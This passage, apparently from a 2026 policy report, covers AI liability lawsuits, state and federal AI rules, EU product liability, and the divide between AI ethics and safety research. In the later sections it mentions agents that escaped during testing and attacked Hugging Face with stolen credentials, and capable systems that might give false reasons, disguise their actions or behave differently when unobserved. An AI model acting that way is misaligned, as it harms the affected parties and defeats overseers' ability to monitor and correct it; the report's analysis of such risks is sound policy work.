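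Neither draft had become law by early December. The November elections changed the balance in Congress, and discussion has moved to what the next Congress might pass. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the election result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, but thinks it could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### One national rule or fifty experiments?

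The best argument for a national law is that it could also protect people in states that have passed no rules of their own. A lender's software can wrongly refuse a borrower in Mississippi as easily as one in Colorado, and it makes little sense for a borrower's right to an appeal to depend on her address.

A single national law would also cost companies less. Suppose a developer with 12 employees sells a hiring tool in 20 states, and adapting its documents and tests costs $30,000 for each state's law. It would spend $600,000, perhaps the salaries of four engineers. A company with 10,000 employees could easily afford the same amount, so separate state laws protect large companies from small competitors. The laws can also conflict in their definitions. New York City and Colorado, for example, differ on how much influence software must have before the law covers it. When a developer builds one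 product to satisfy the strictest large state, that state in effect makes rules for people who can't vote there.

State experiments have a different advantage, because nobody yet knows which rules work. New York City's bias audits looked sensible in 2021. If Congress had copied them that year and barred the states from trying other rules, the country would share the weaknesses of New York's law. Instead, Connecticut and Illinois have chosen different approaches, so researchers can compare the results. A state can also correct its mistake faster than Congress can.

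States can also act sooner than Congress. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, called it "foolish" to wait for Congress. He counted more than 150 AI bills there, most of which had not received a committee vote. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity costs.

A federal minimum that lets states go further would keep many of the benefits of both federal and state rules. It would protect the borrower in Mississippi while letting Colorado try something stricter, and shared federal definitions would save small developers some money. Companies would still not have a single rule. If Congress decided they needed one, it could set the duties itself and let state attorneys general enforce them, as it already does with the federal law on children's online privacy.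 Replacing state rules with a three-year freeze would be much harder to justify, because it would do nothing for the borrower in Mississippi and might remove the protection the borrower in Colorado has.

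## When can an injured person sue, and whom?

State attorneys general choose which companies to sue, and the penalties they win generally go to the state. An injured person who wants compensation usually has to sue for it herself. She normally has to prove that the company was at fault or its product was defective, that she suffered a kind of harm the law compensates, and that the fault or defect caused the harm.

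### Why AI makes each one harder to prove

A claimant can prove negligence by showing that the company did not take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, she can win even against a careful manufacturer if its product had a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning. A chatbot's dangerous reply leaves no broken part for an engineer to examine, as a car's failed brakes would. The chatbot may also answer differently next time, and the developer holds the test results that would show whether it knew of the problem. A company may also argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

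Harm is much more obvious after a death than after a rejected job application. In the earlier example of a slightly biased hiring tool, each rejected woman had about a 1 in 91 chance of having lost an interview because of the bias. Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that her claim is more likely true than not. Statistics that prove discrimination against the whole group are therefore weak evidence that the bias lost a particular woman an interview.

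Claimants must also prove causation separately for each victim. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in 2025, and their estates sued separately. Courthouse News reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg distinguished two questions: whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death, and whether it did so in a way that caused his. He added that OpenAI might have known of one risk but not the other.

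### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a chatbot's false promise

All three elements were unusually easy to prove in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after travel.

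Moffatt had no lawyer. The tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers need not check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

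The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today points out, so its reasoning doesn't bind judges. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the promise, and the loss was just the difference between two fares. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a company that can produce a clear disclaimer might do better.

### Mobley v. Workday: can a software developer discriminate?

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its software screened him out of more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Federal discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire.

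In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could be the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that employers had let its software do part of the hiring by rejecting some applicants and advancing others. A company that sells an employer a spreadsheet does not take part in hiring in this way. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Workday had told the court that customers using its tools had rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

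*Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that claims against Workday of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law survived another challenge in June 2026. Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" because it would expose a Californian company to the laws of all 50 states. The case continues, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

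If courts accept the agency theory, an applicant could sue one developer instead of a hundred employers. Because the developer's records cover many employers, they could also reveal a disadvantage too small to detect in one employer's records.

Such a suit can lead to both a payment and limits on how a company uses its system. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had rented for more than 16 years when a landlord turned her down because of a score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. She had a housing voucher, through which a public agency would pay much of her rent. She and other applicants sued in 2022, alleging that the score relied heavily on credit history, ignored the vouchers, and disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled for about $2.3 million, and a judge approved the agreement in November 2024. The settlement bars SafeRent from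 scoring voucher holders for five years unless an outside body acceptable to the plaintiffs has validated the score.

That condition protects future applicants who have never heard of the lawsuit. It also requires more than New York City's hiring law does, because SafeRent can't keep using a score that fails the test. But the condition binds only SafeRent, and only until late 2029.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies: product or speech?

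Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, tested whether strict product liability applies to a chatbot. Character Technologies, which ran Character.AI, asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. The company argued that its app was a service and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its characters' replies.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed on 21 May 2025. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the chats. She was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech, but she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it.

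Design and expression are hard to separate in a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a design issue. When a character tells a child it loves him, that is expression, but the company may also have trained the model to talk that way because it keeps people chatting. Chambers' guide for lawyers, *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), describes courts that ask whether a particular feature works like a traditional component or safety mechanism, without first deciding whether all software is a product.

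The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges can still disagree with it. In a separate suit over the Florida State shooting, a widow was still arguing in autumn 2026 that free speech could not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Raine v. OpenAI: what caused a death?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

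OpenAI mainly disputes causation, saying that ChatGPT told the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Neither point settles the case, because under California law a defect has to be a substantial factor in the death, not the only one, and a chatbot that repeatedly tells someone to seek help can still do harm in its other replies. But the parents have to persuade a jury that a safer chatbot would probably have prevented his death. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act that breaks the chain of causation, though they make exceptions.

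A later case concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If the court accepts that evidence, OpenAI will find it harder to attribute his death to an existing condition.

On 3 February 2026, a judge combined Raine's case with 11 others for joint management, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. Of the eight cases in the original request, five concerned deaths, and two of the dead were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Joint management spares the courts from repeating work and reduces the risk of conflicting rulings, but it can mean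 a longer wait for a family that sued early. The order paused all 12 cases until the court assigned a new judge.

By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, and OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If the judge agrees, the families will have to prove that OpenAI was careless, not just that its design was unsafe. The suits were still pending when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* appeared that day.

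### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a company's own servers, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would be much weaker in a European court. A company could still argue that a complaint about a chatbot's advice concerns information, not software, because the directive's preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop outside a commercial activity. It applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

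The directive also makes proof easier. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose this evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

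The presumption about broken safety rules will be of limited use at first, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest and a developer can't breach them before then.

A bigger limit is the kind of loss that the directive covers:

| What happened | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A driver-assistance fault causes a crash that breaks a passenger's leg | Yes |
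| A chatbot's defect causes a psychological illness | Yes, if a doctor certifies a recognised condition |
| An AI assistant deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| The same assistant deletes a shop's accounts | No, because the data is for professional use |
| A chatbot's wrong tax advice costs someone €3,000 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A hiring tool rejects a woman because of her sex | No, because discrimination alone is not covered |

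The 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software, still applies to products marketed before 9 December. If a developer substantially modifies such a product after that date, the new rules apply.

### The directive that Europe dropped

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people such as the rejected applicant bring fault-based claims under national law. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved a relevant breach of duty, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

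Under EU discrimination law, once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it. But the Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to see how the employer chose, although a national court may count a refusal to explain against the employer. She can also claim compensation if a company breaks data protection law. She has no common European right to obtain evidence about the hiring tool for a damages claim, so she has to rely on her own country's procedure, which may give her very little.

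### What lawsuits do better than regulators, and worse

Regulators rarely compensate victims, and they don't always demand the documents that a determined claimant will. American claimants can obtain records of a company's design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments before trial. Chambers notes that defendants may bear the burden of producing these records even in cases they eventually win. The records can also help regulators and other families, unless a settlement keeps them secret.

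A suit can also occasionally prevent harm. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But she already knew of the danger and who posed it, while most victims sue only after they are injured.

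Cost determines which victims can sue. Suppose a chatbot case needs $400,000 of expert and legal work, which the lawyer funds in return for a third of any award. The lawyer needs an award of $1.2 million to break even, and more to cover the risk of losing. A lawyer might take that case over a death, but not over a wrongly refused $5,000 loan. Moffatt recovered a small sum only because the tribunal was cheap and the evidence was simple.

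Group claims help by spreading the cost of suing, but each person's loss may still be small. In the hiring example, 200 of the 18,200 rejected women lost an interview because of the bias. If an interview was worth $2,000 on average, the total loss was $400,000, or about $22 for each rejected woman before legal fees. Changing the tool would be worth far more to the next 20,000 applicants. A regulator can order that change without finding the 200 victims, so inspection suits this kind of harm better than litigation. A fine would not compensate the family for a death like Adam Raine's, so the parents need the right to sue even if regulators do their job well.

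### Arbitration and insurance

In the United States, a user may already have given up the right to go to court by accepting a company's terms. Many companies' terms require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury, usually in closed proceedings. The terms often forbid group claims too, which makes a loss as small as $22 impossible to pursue in practice. One mother told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration and argued that its terms limited its liability to $100. The company denied asserting that limit.

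Arbitration clauses don't bind everyone. A court may let a child cancel a contract, and someone attacked by a chatbot's user has usually never agreed to the clause. A clause in one company's terms may also not protect another company. In an antitrust case, a federal judge refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Legislators could bar these clauses in cases of death, serious injury or discrimination, as Congress did in 2022 for sexual harassment and assault.

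Even a claimant who wins in court needs a defendant that can pay. Character.AI's bankruptcy filing in October 2026 shows that a chatbot company can run out of money while families are still suing. Liability insurance could protect victims from that. Insurers might also charge a developer less if it tests its chatbot well, but they need records of past losses to set a price, and few exist for AI. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, and since January 2026 insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI. Others have begun to sell cover specifically for chatbot errors. A law could require developers of high-risk systems to carry insurance, as drivers must, but a small company might then be unable to find cover it could afford.

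## How do everyday safeguards relate to research on superintelligence?

Researchers who study superintelligence and those who study everyday harms, such as biased hiring tools and false fraud accusations, both want to protect people from AI. They often disagree about which danger deserves money, attention and new laws. Many superintelligence researchers fear that an AI system could escape human control and cause a global disaster. A lawsuit can compensate the family of one chatbot user, but it would be of little use after a disaster on that scale.

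### Two research communities

AI ethics research focuses on fairness, accountability and the harm that deployed systems already cause. It grew out of studies of such systems, including a 2018 test which found that facial analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Researchers in the field audit systems, interview the people affected, and ask who should be held responsible for the harm. They often propose changes to laws or institutions, and sometimes conclude that nobody should build the system.

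AI safety research centres on keeping AI systems, especially highly capable ones, reliable and under human control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligent system could destroy humanity if people failed to control it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such worries into engineering questions, including how to stop a system from earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and how people can supervise a system when they can't fully check its work. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good, has strongly influenced the field.

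Ethics researchers and safety researchers would ask different questions about the same hiring tool. An ethics researcher might compare how often it rejects women and men, and ask whether applicants had any say in its design. A safety researcher might ask whether the underlying model has learned to produce answers its testers approve of instead of doing the job, and whether it would behave differently when nobody was monitoring it.

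Ethics researchers commonly complain that safety researchers' speculation about extinction diverts resources from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers commonly object that ethics researchers' calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

### How far apart are they?

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between safety and ethics research by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords and had a language model discard the irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from that field's list, and as mixed if they came from both lists. They used the same method to classify the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

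In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two communities counts once in the overall figure but lowers the share for each community. The percentages imply that, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. The communities are more separate than chance would explain, since only about 51 of every 100 collaborations would have stayed within one community if the same people had chosen partners regardless of field.

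But these numbers are consistent only if the calculation leaves out mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. The 83% therefore measures how rarely specialists on one side work with specialists on the other. Half of the regular authors have published work that uses vocabulary from both sides.

The paper's summary also reports that 5% of papers supply over 85% of the links between the communities. The detailed results give a similar figure for people, with 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher passing through the best-connected 5% of authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection is fragile, but the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with the divide, because a few prolific people connect the network however its members are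 labelled. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

The study covers only conference papers, and much safety research appears elsewhere. Researchers can also use each other's work without writing papers together.

For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4% as "disengaged". Of the other 163 papers, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without really connecting them, 59 connected them, and 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

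The 95.4% is less damning than it sounds, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions but give the same label to any paper on another subject. A paper on how to explain a refused loan, for example, has no particular reason to discuss extinction. The ratings were also hard to make consistently. Agreement between the researchers and the model was only moderate at first, and became substantial after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings.

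### What safety papers say about harm

In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11% of safety abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Fewer than 1% used evidence from deployed systems.

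The study's definitions explain part of this gap. It assigned most work on social bias to ethics, and it did not count an abstract as mentioning harm to people if the abstract mentioned only catastrophic risk. A paper about preventing an engineered pandemic could therefore be counted in the 89%. Silva acknowledges this problem for race and adds a check that avoids it. Of 254 papers focused on race in either field, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

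The study also suggests that doomsday scenarios are a small part of safety researchers' work. Just 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with controlling models that might resist, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Almost three quarters were about interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. These methods could also help with ordinary products. For example, an auditor could use interpretability to find out why a hiring tool gives women lower scores.

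### Problems the two fields share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The two fields overlap most clearly on the question of whose values an AI system should follow. For example, a safety researcher may develop a method for training a model on people's preferences, while an ethics researcher asks whose preferences to use and what happens when people disagree.

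Safeguards from one field can undermine those from the other. Silva describes several studies in which filters for toxic language and training meant to make models harmless disadvantaged speakers of African American English. A company that installs such a filter to make its chatbot safer could make it less fair without noticing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying such conflicts systematically and asking who bears the harm.

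They also found little joint work on enforcement. Among the papers that bridged the fields, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 from ethics did. These numbers are small, but the gap is surprising because ethics researchers have long experience with auditing.

### Does concern about superintelligence distract from present harm?

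Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harm into three steps. The argument requires that there be some effect, such as more hype and investment, that talk of extinction cause it, and that it draw effort away from present harm. They doubt that such talk caused the increased investment, because ChatGPT's success more simply explains both the money and the fear. The argument may still hold for public attention, research, philanthropy or law, and the evidence differs for each.

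The best-tested question is whether warnings about existential risk draw public attention away from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In February, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In May they rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in June they rated all three.

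| Effect of reading about extinction | Experiment | Change in average rating | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| The same | June | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | February | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| The same | June | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | No |
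| Impact of present harm | May | −0.42 on a 10-point scale | Narrowly not (p = 0.051) |
| The same | June | +0.11 on a 10-point scale | No |

The adjustment accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested. The May result is the only one in the table that looks like distraction, and it disappeared in the larger June experiment. In June, participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones. The headlines apparently made people worry more about extinction without making them worry less about bias or lost jobs.

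But these are ratings, and a person can rate every danger highly, while foundations have limited money and legislative committees have limited time for hearings. The experiments also measured opinions after a few headlines, not after years of news coverage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on LessWrong, goes too far in citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more carefully that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

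Messages about present harm may win more support for regulation than warnings about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

Safety research has grown much faster than ethics research, though both have grown. By Silva's count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and kept roughly the same share. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, however, the ethics share fell to 4.2%, so ethics became a smaller part of the research that engineers are most likely to see. The figures can't show how many young researchers would have chosen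 ethics if safety had offered fewer jobs.

### Where the money goes

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown substantially. The biggest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving in 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, though it notes that many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice.

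The nearest equivalent for present concerns is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. Its $500 million commitment, announced in October 2025 in MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*, is for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security over five years. That averages $100 million a year, less than the $160 million that Coefficient Giving has approved for a single new safety organisation. The coalition's first joint grants totalled $18 million.

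These totals overstate the imbalance, because Humanity AI isn't the only source of money for everyday safeguards. Civil rights groups, universities and legal aid centres do much of this work from general budgets that no AI database includes. Some of the safety money also helps with present harm. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, includes AI's effects on young people in its programme. The foundation's separate $50 million fund for 163 community organisations mainly helps them explore uses of AI, so it belongs in neither total.

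A large funding gap doesn't prove that research on superintelligence takes money from everyday safeguards. Proving that would require finding a donor who would otherwise have paid for bias audits. Coefficient Giving's other causes are mainly global health, farm animals and biosecurity, and it says it is increasing its giving to those as well. The two fields more plausibly compete for people, because Coefficient encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to attract talent, and an engineer who can test a model for deception could also test a hiring tool.

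Organisations working on extinction risk or on discrimination may hesitate to criticise AI companies if they depend on gifts funded by those companies' shares. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links a possible $40 billion a year in new giving to two companies' stock market listings. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

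California has shown that a legislature can address both everyday harm and catastrophic risk. In autumn 2025 it enacted its companion chatbot law and its law on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, within weeks of each other. The two aims conflict more in Congress, where the June 2026 draft proposed audits of leading laboratories in exchange for a freeze on state laws on AI development. If a deal like that passed, people could gain protection against catastrophe but lose some protection against everyday harm. The bargain would cause that loss, because Congress could require audits without blocking a state's bias test.

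### Four views of what should come first

People who put present harm first can point to known victims and practical remedies, such as having someone read Michigan's fraud files. Nobody can check in the same way whether a grant for research on superintelligence has made extinction less likely. They can also argue that putting extinction first is unfair, because people who suffer discrimination would always have to wait. When an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, for example, he replied that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva points out that most leading developers' safety policies set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

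However, the fact that AI systems are known to harm people today doesn't make a future disaster unlikely. Silva also repeats an argument that the safety movement's ideas descend from eugenics. Even if that history is right, it doesn't show whether a highly capable system would be hard to control.

The case for putting superintelligence first is that it could kill everyone, leaving no later generation to correct the mistake. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed "AI doomsday", argues that the worse a possible outcome is, the less evidence people should need to take it seriously. Such calculations depend on probabilities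 that nobody can measure, and they don't show that any particular project lowers the risk. But the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents has made the concern less abstract.

Forecast timelines have also shortened. Coefficient Giving cites rapid progress and AI agents that write software among its reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner. "Q3.5 Timelines Update", published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Other forecasters expect a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation.

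The difference matters because laws can take years to apply. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its main duties for hiring tools will not apply until December 2027. If the AI Futures Project is right, a safeguard that takes six years will arrive too late for the systems it is meant to control. If Erdil is right, legislators would have time to replace a rule that fails, perhaps twice.

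In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the choice between everyday safeguards and research on superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades. They expect AI to spread slowly too, because companies have to turn better models into useful products and organisations then have to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this leaves time to keep control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict who may have powerful models, because they think restrictions concentrate power.

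Surveys of businesses support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow, since executives at firms that use AI spend very little of their week on it. The July attack is harder to reconcile with their view, because OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, before any customer had decided whether to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the agents used stolen credentials and a software flaw, which are ordinary security problems with ordinary remedies. That answer is reasonable as long as defenders can find and close such gaps faster than the agents can exploit them.

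The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of the 2026 mapping study, distinguishes a "decisive" AI disaster, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an "accumulative" one, in which present harms build up to catastrophe. For example, fake videos might erode trust in news, automated hacking might weaken power and payment networks, and job losses might deepen political conflict. A shock that a healthy society would have survived could then cause a collapse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) made the related argument that existing AI can worsen other threats to humanity, but presented this as only a first step and called for estimates of how likely such paths are.

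This view gives someone who cares only about extinction a reason to support some everyday safeguards, but not all of them. A hiring tool that slightly disadvantages women is unjust, and applicants deserve protection from it, even though it is hard to see how it would bring down a civilisation.

### Laws for frontier developers and laws for everyone else

Laws about catastrophic risk differ from consumer rules mainly in what triggers them. California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, regardless of how customers later use it. The law places more duties on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

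| Law | Who must comply | What triggers the duties | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Training or releasing a very large model; a critical safety incident | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same; incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Applies from January 2027 |
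| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, whatever their size | A chatbot that can sustain a relationship | Injured users | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Mainly companies that use decision software | Software that materially influences a consequential decision | Attorney general | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Consumer rules rarely cover internal use, because there is no consumer until somebody releases a product. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a model. A large developer's report must include its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators "if any", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier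 model disclosure law* (2025).

The law doesn't require outside evaluators. An earlier version would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York City requires employers to hire an independent auditor for a hiring tool, so in this respect its rule for résumé filters is stricter than the law for the most powerful AI models.

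SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The single-incident requirement excludes most of the harm in everyday use. Robodebt wronged over 400,000 people, but through separate letters. Similarly, if a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 homes, those deaths would not be a single incident. Consumer law covers such cases but is a poor fit for a model that nobody outside the laboratory has used. A company like OpenAI needs to comply with both SB 53 and consumer law, since it trains frontier models and also runs a chatbot that teenagers confide in.

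### Which safeguards would still work?

If a far more capable system decided loans, refused borrowers would still need a reason and a way to appeal. It is harder to know whether the same safeguards would also protect people from a system that pursued goals nobody intended.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before launch | Danger begins at launch | Only if it moves earlier, to training and internal use |
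| Public register | Somebody admits that the system exists | Yes, if it includes unreleased models |
| Bias audit | Many similar decisions to compare | Yes for discrimination; no for a rare disaster |
| Notice and explanation | The stated reasons are the real ones | Partly; a capable system could give a convincing false reason |
| Crisis protocol for chatbots | A simpler program can recognise danger | Partly; a capable system could disguise what it is doing |
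| Whistleblower protection | Employees see problems before outsiders do | Yes; SB 53 already includes it |
| Incident reporting | Small failures come before large ones | Yes, if near misses count |
| Outside testing | The system behaves the same in tests and in use | Partly |
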